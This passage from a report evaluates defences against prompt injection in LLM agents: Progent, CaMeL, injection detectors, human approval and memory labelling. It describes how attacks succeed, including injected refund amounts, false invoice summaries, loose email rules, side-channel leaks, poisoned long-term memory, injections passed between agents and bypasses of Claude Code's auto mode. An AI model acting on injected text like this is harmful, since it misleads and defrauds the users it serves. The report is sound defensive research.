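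On average, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. The researchers think the wording meant to reassure the policy model also made the instruction less forceful for the agent. They didn't test the adaptive attack without Progent, so their results don't show how much of its failure was due to the defence. In banking, the adaptive attack did slightly better than the fixed one. The researchers dismiss the 1.8-point difference as within one standard deviation, although it is larger than both standard deviations they report (0.7 and 1.3). With three runs, it is still weak evidence of a real increase.

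The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and call the result preliminary. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, and the paper hasn't been peer reviewed. A stronger attacker might also do better by practising on the exact policy model in use. Ma and colleagues, who tested Progent with *AutoDojo*, say that an attack success rate is only a lower bound if the attacker practised on a different model.

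*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the test program inserts the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker already had complete control of the model. The result therefore doesn't depend on the quality of the injection. Some attacks fail even without a defence, for example because the agent hasn't yet fetched the data they need. But any harmful call that gets through shows a gap in the rules, whatever the model would have done. This test is closer to OWASP's advice, which assumes that someone will fool the model.

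### Permitted actions with harmful values

Rules about which tools an agent may use can't stop an attack that needs only the tools the task requires. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues built 90 such cases at Amazon for *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026). In one, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which lists $899.99. The buyer's evidence lists $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to issue a refund, so the attack only has to change the amount.

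The buyer can ask for the higher amount outright, cite an invented policy that adds a repair cost, warn that a lower refund will cause a chargeback, or state that $1,074.99 is the authorised total. Most of these are claims rather than instructions. In every case, the user's request specifies which record or procedure settles the question, so the agent can answer it correctly.

The table shows averages over five models, none of them among the newest.

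| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool output | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| ARGUS, which checks the evidence for each action | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Detecting and removing injections (part of DRIFT) | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent was almost no help. Zhang and colleagues looked closely at two of the models, and Progent blocked eight of the 116 harmful calls they issued. Progent checks a tool's arguments but doesn't track where their values came from, so a refund of $1,074.99 can look as legitimate as one of $899.99.

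The detector did much better than Progent here. With the detector in place, attacks that told the agent what to do succeeded in 2.4% of cases, and attacks that misstated a fact succeeded in 12.1%. Detectors and system-level defences therefore miss different attacks, which is a reason to use both.

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack because it required values such as an amount or a recipient to come from trusted fields. But the agent completed only 13.3% of its ordinary tasks, which also left it few chances to issue a wrong refund. CaMeL's developers reported a much higher completion rate, 77%, on AgentDojo. Zhang and colleagues had to write the policies and labels for their own environments, so another team's version might complete more tasks. Their tasks also rely heavily on values that the agent finds while it works, which is where CaMeL is most restrictive.

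*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) also reports low usefulness for CaMeL on newly generated cases, where it completed 27.5% of the tasks, compared with 90% for the detector PromptArmor. Attacks succeeded in 2.5% of cases with CaMeL, 7.5% with PromptArmor and 17.5% with no defence. These percentages are consistent with about 40 cases, which would mean that one attack succeeded against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor. Those counts are too small to show which is safer, but the difference in usefulness is large.

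Zhang and colleagues suggest that a defence should accept each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. For example, the order record could set a refund, while the buyer's message could only explain the complaint. For every kind of task, someone would still have to decide which source has authority over which value.

### False answers

Neither CaMeL nor Progent protects against injections that change what the agent tells the user. With Barracuda's invoice email, for instance, the assistant only reads mail and writes a summary, and it has permission to do both. The harm comes later, if the user acts on the false payment details.

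Narisetty and colleagues say CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this problem, and Shi and colleagues say the same about Progent. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the lesser consequences that its rule doesn't prevent, but it may be serious for a company that pays the wrong account as a result.

Programs outside the model can check answers for some kinds of harm. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract hidden secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application that checked each answer before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works when the developer knows what must not appear in an answer, but it has no comparable way to detect a false but believable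 sentence about an invoice.

### Rules that allow too much

A rule protects the user only if it is correct. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people easily make mistakes when they write Progent's rules by hand, and that automatic updates may loosen the rules when a tool output contains an injection. Rules that look reasonable may still be too loose. For example, if a company lets its agent send email but doesn't restrict the recipients, an attacker can put stolen data in an ordinary-looking message.

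Cursor's list of safe commands, discussed earlier, failed because an attacker could change what those commands did. Help Net Security mentions a related flaw in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, where the agent's own output could change the limits of the sandbox meant to contain it. In both products, the attacker could influence something the restriction relied on.

Agents that type commands into a shell are especially hard to restrict, because one command can do many things. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and CaMeL to a shell agent. The Progent version broke each command into parts and compared them with a list drawn from the user's task. Neither adaptation measurably improved security in tests with five models. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, so the result is evidence of how hard it is to adapt these systems to a shell, and only weak evidence about the original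 designs.

Even strict rules can let information leak indirectly. Suppose a plan opens one web page if a confidential salary is above a certain amount and another if it isn't. The agent never sends the figure, but whoever runs the two pages can learn something about it from which one the agent opens. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general type against their own system, one using error messages, and acknowledged that it remains vulnerable to them.

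### Human approval

When the rules can't decide, most of these designs ask a person. Progent's perfect result with human review shows that this can work if the reviewer pays attention, but not what a busy office worker would do. Shi and colleagues list mistaken approvals among Progent's limits, and Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning.

Approval requests have the same base-rate problem as alarms from a detector. Suppose a worker receives ten requests a day and one in a thousand comes from an attack. On average, she would approve harmless requests for about 100 working days before seeing a harmful one, and by then she might well approve it without reading it. Fewer requests would help, and Progent reduces the number, since only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

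The reviewer also needs enough information to decide. A request to send the salary file to an unknown address is obviously suspicious, but a request to approve a $1,074.99 refund looks normal unless the reviewer also sees the order record.

Some products now let a model make more of these decisions. According to a 2026 entry in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code for three of its subscription plans. Auto mode's classifier doesn't get tired, but it makes security depend on a model's judgement again. Rehberger's successful attacks on auto mode show that a skilled person can get past it.

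### Poisoned memory and messages between agents

Meta's rule applies within a single session, and Meta treats a new session as a fresh start, but an agent with long-term memory can carry information from one session to the next. It could save a note from a stranger's email on Monday, then open company files and send messages on Tuesday with that note still in its memory. Each session appears to follow the rule, but together they have all three properties. The OpenClaw attack on Discord worked through memory in a similar way.

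To prevent this, a system would have to save the label with each note, so that on Tuesday the agent still treats Monday's note as a stranger's text. Labels can get lost. Narisetty and colleagues note that in FIDES, which labels data much as CaMeL does, a value counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

The same problem arises when agents exchange messages. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an injection that starts in a database and passes from one agent to another. If the second agent treats the first one's message as a trusted request, it may build its plan around the attacker's words.

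### Tasks that need everything at once

Some useful tasks require an agent to act on a stranger's text. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. A fixed plan can handle this because the user has named the possible action in advance, but the email's sender still chooses the time and title of the meeting.

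These defences are harder to apply when the user asks the agent to do whatever an email says. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* points out that a design like CaMeL can't plan such a task, because the steps are in text that the planning model isn't allowed to read. In *AutoDojo*, adapted attacks also got past detectors most often on requests of this kind. The developer can ask the user to approve the steps, let the agent work unsupervised and accept the risk, or not offer the feature.

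Meta expects its rule to suit some popular uses poorly, such as agents that work in the background, because stopping to ask a person defeats their purpose. It is looking into whether other AI systems, including its own LlamaFirewall, could supervise such agents, but that would bring back the weaknesses of judges.

### Adoption and the Agent Control Standard

Software companies already use simple system-level fixes after an attack becomes public. Willison lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat, in which researchers found ways to steal data through injection. He writes that the companies fixed nearly all of these flaws quickly, usually by blocking the route the data took out of the system. This stopped that particular theft, although the model could still be fooled in the same way.

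There is less evidence that companies use complete systems such as CaMeL or Progent. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to several common tools for building agents, including LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, which shows that developers could adopt it without much work. Attack success fell to around 1% in their tests. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to check who an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. It warns that a valid login doesn't by itself establish which actions the agent may take.

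Many companies would have to find out which agents their employees are using before they could apply rules to those agents. Help Net Security cites IBM data showing that only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting AI tools that staff use without approval.

In September 2026, OWASP announced that its generative AI security project had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard is meant to extend the project's advice on agents to enforcement while the agents run. The announcement includes no test results for the standard and no examples of products that follow it.
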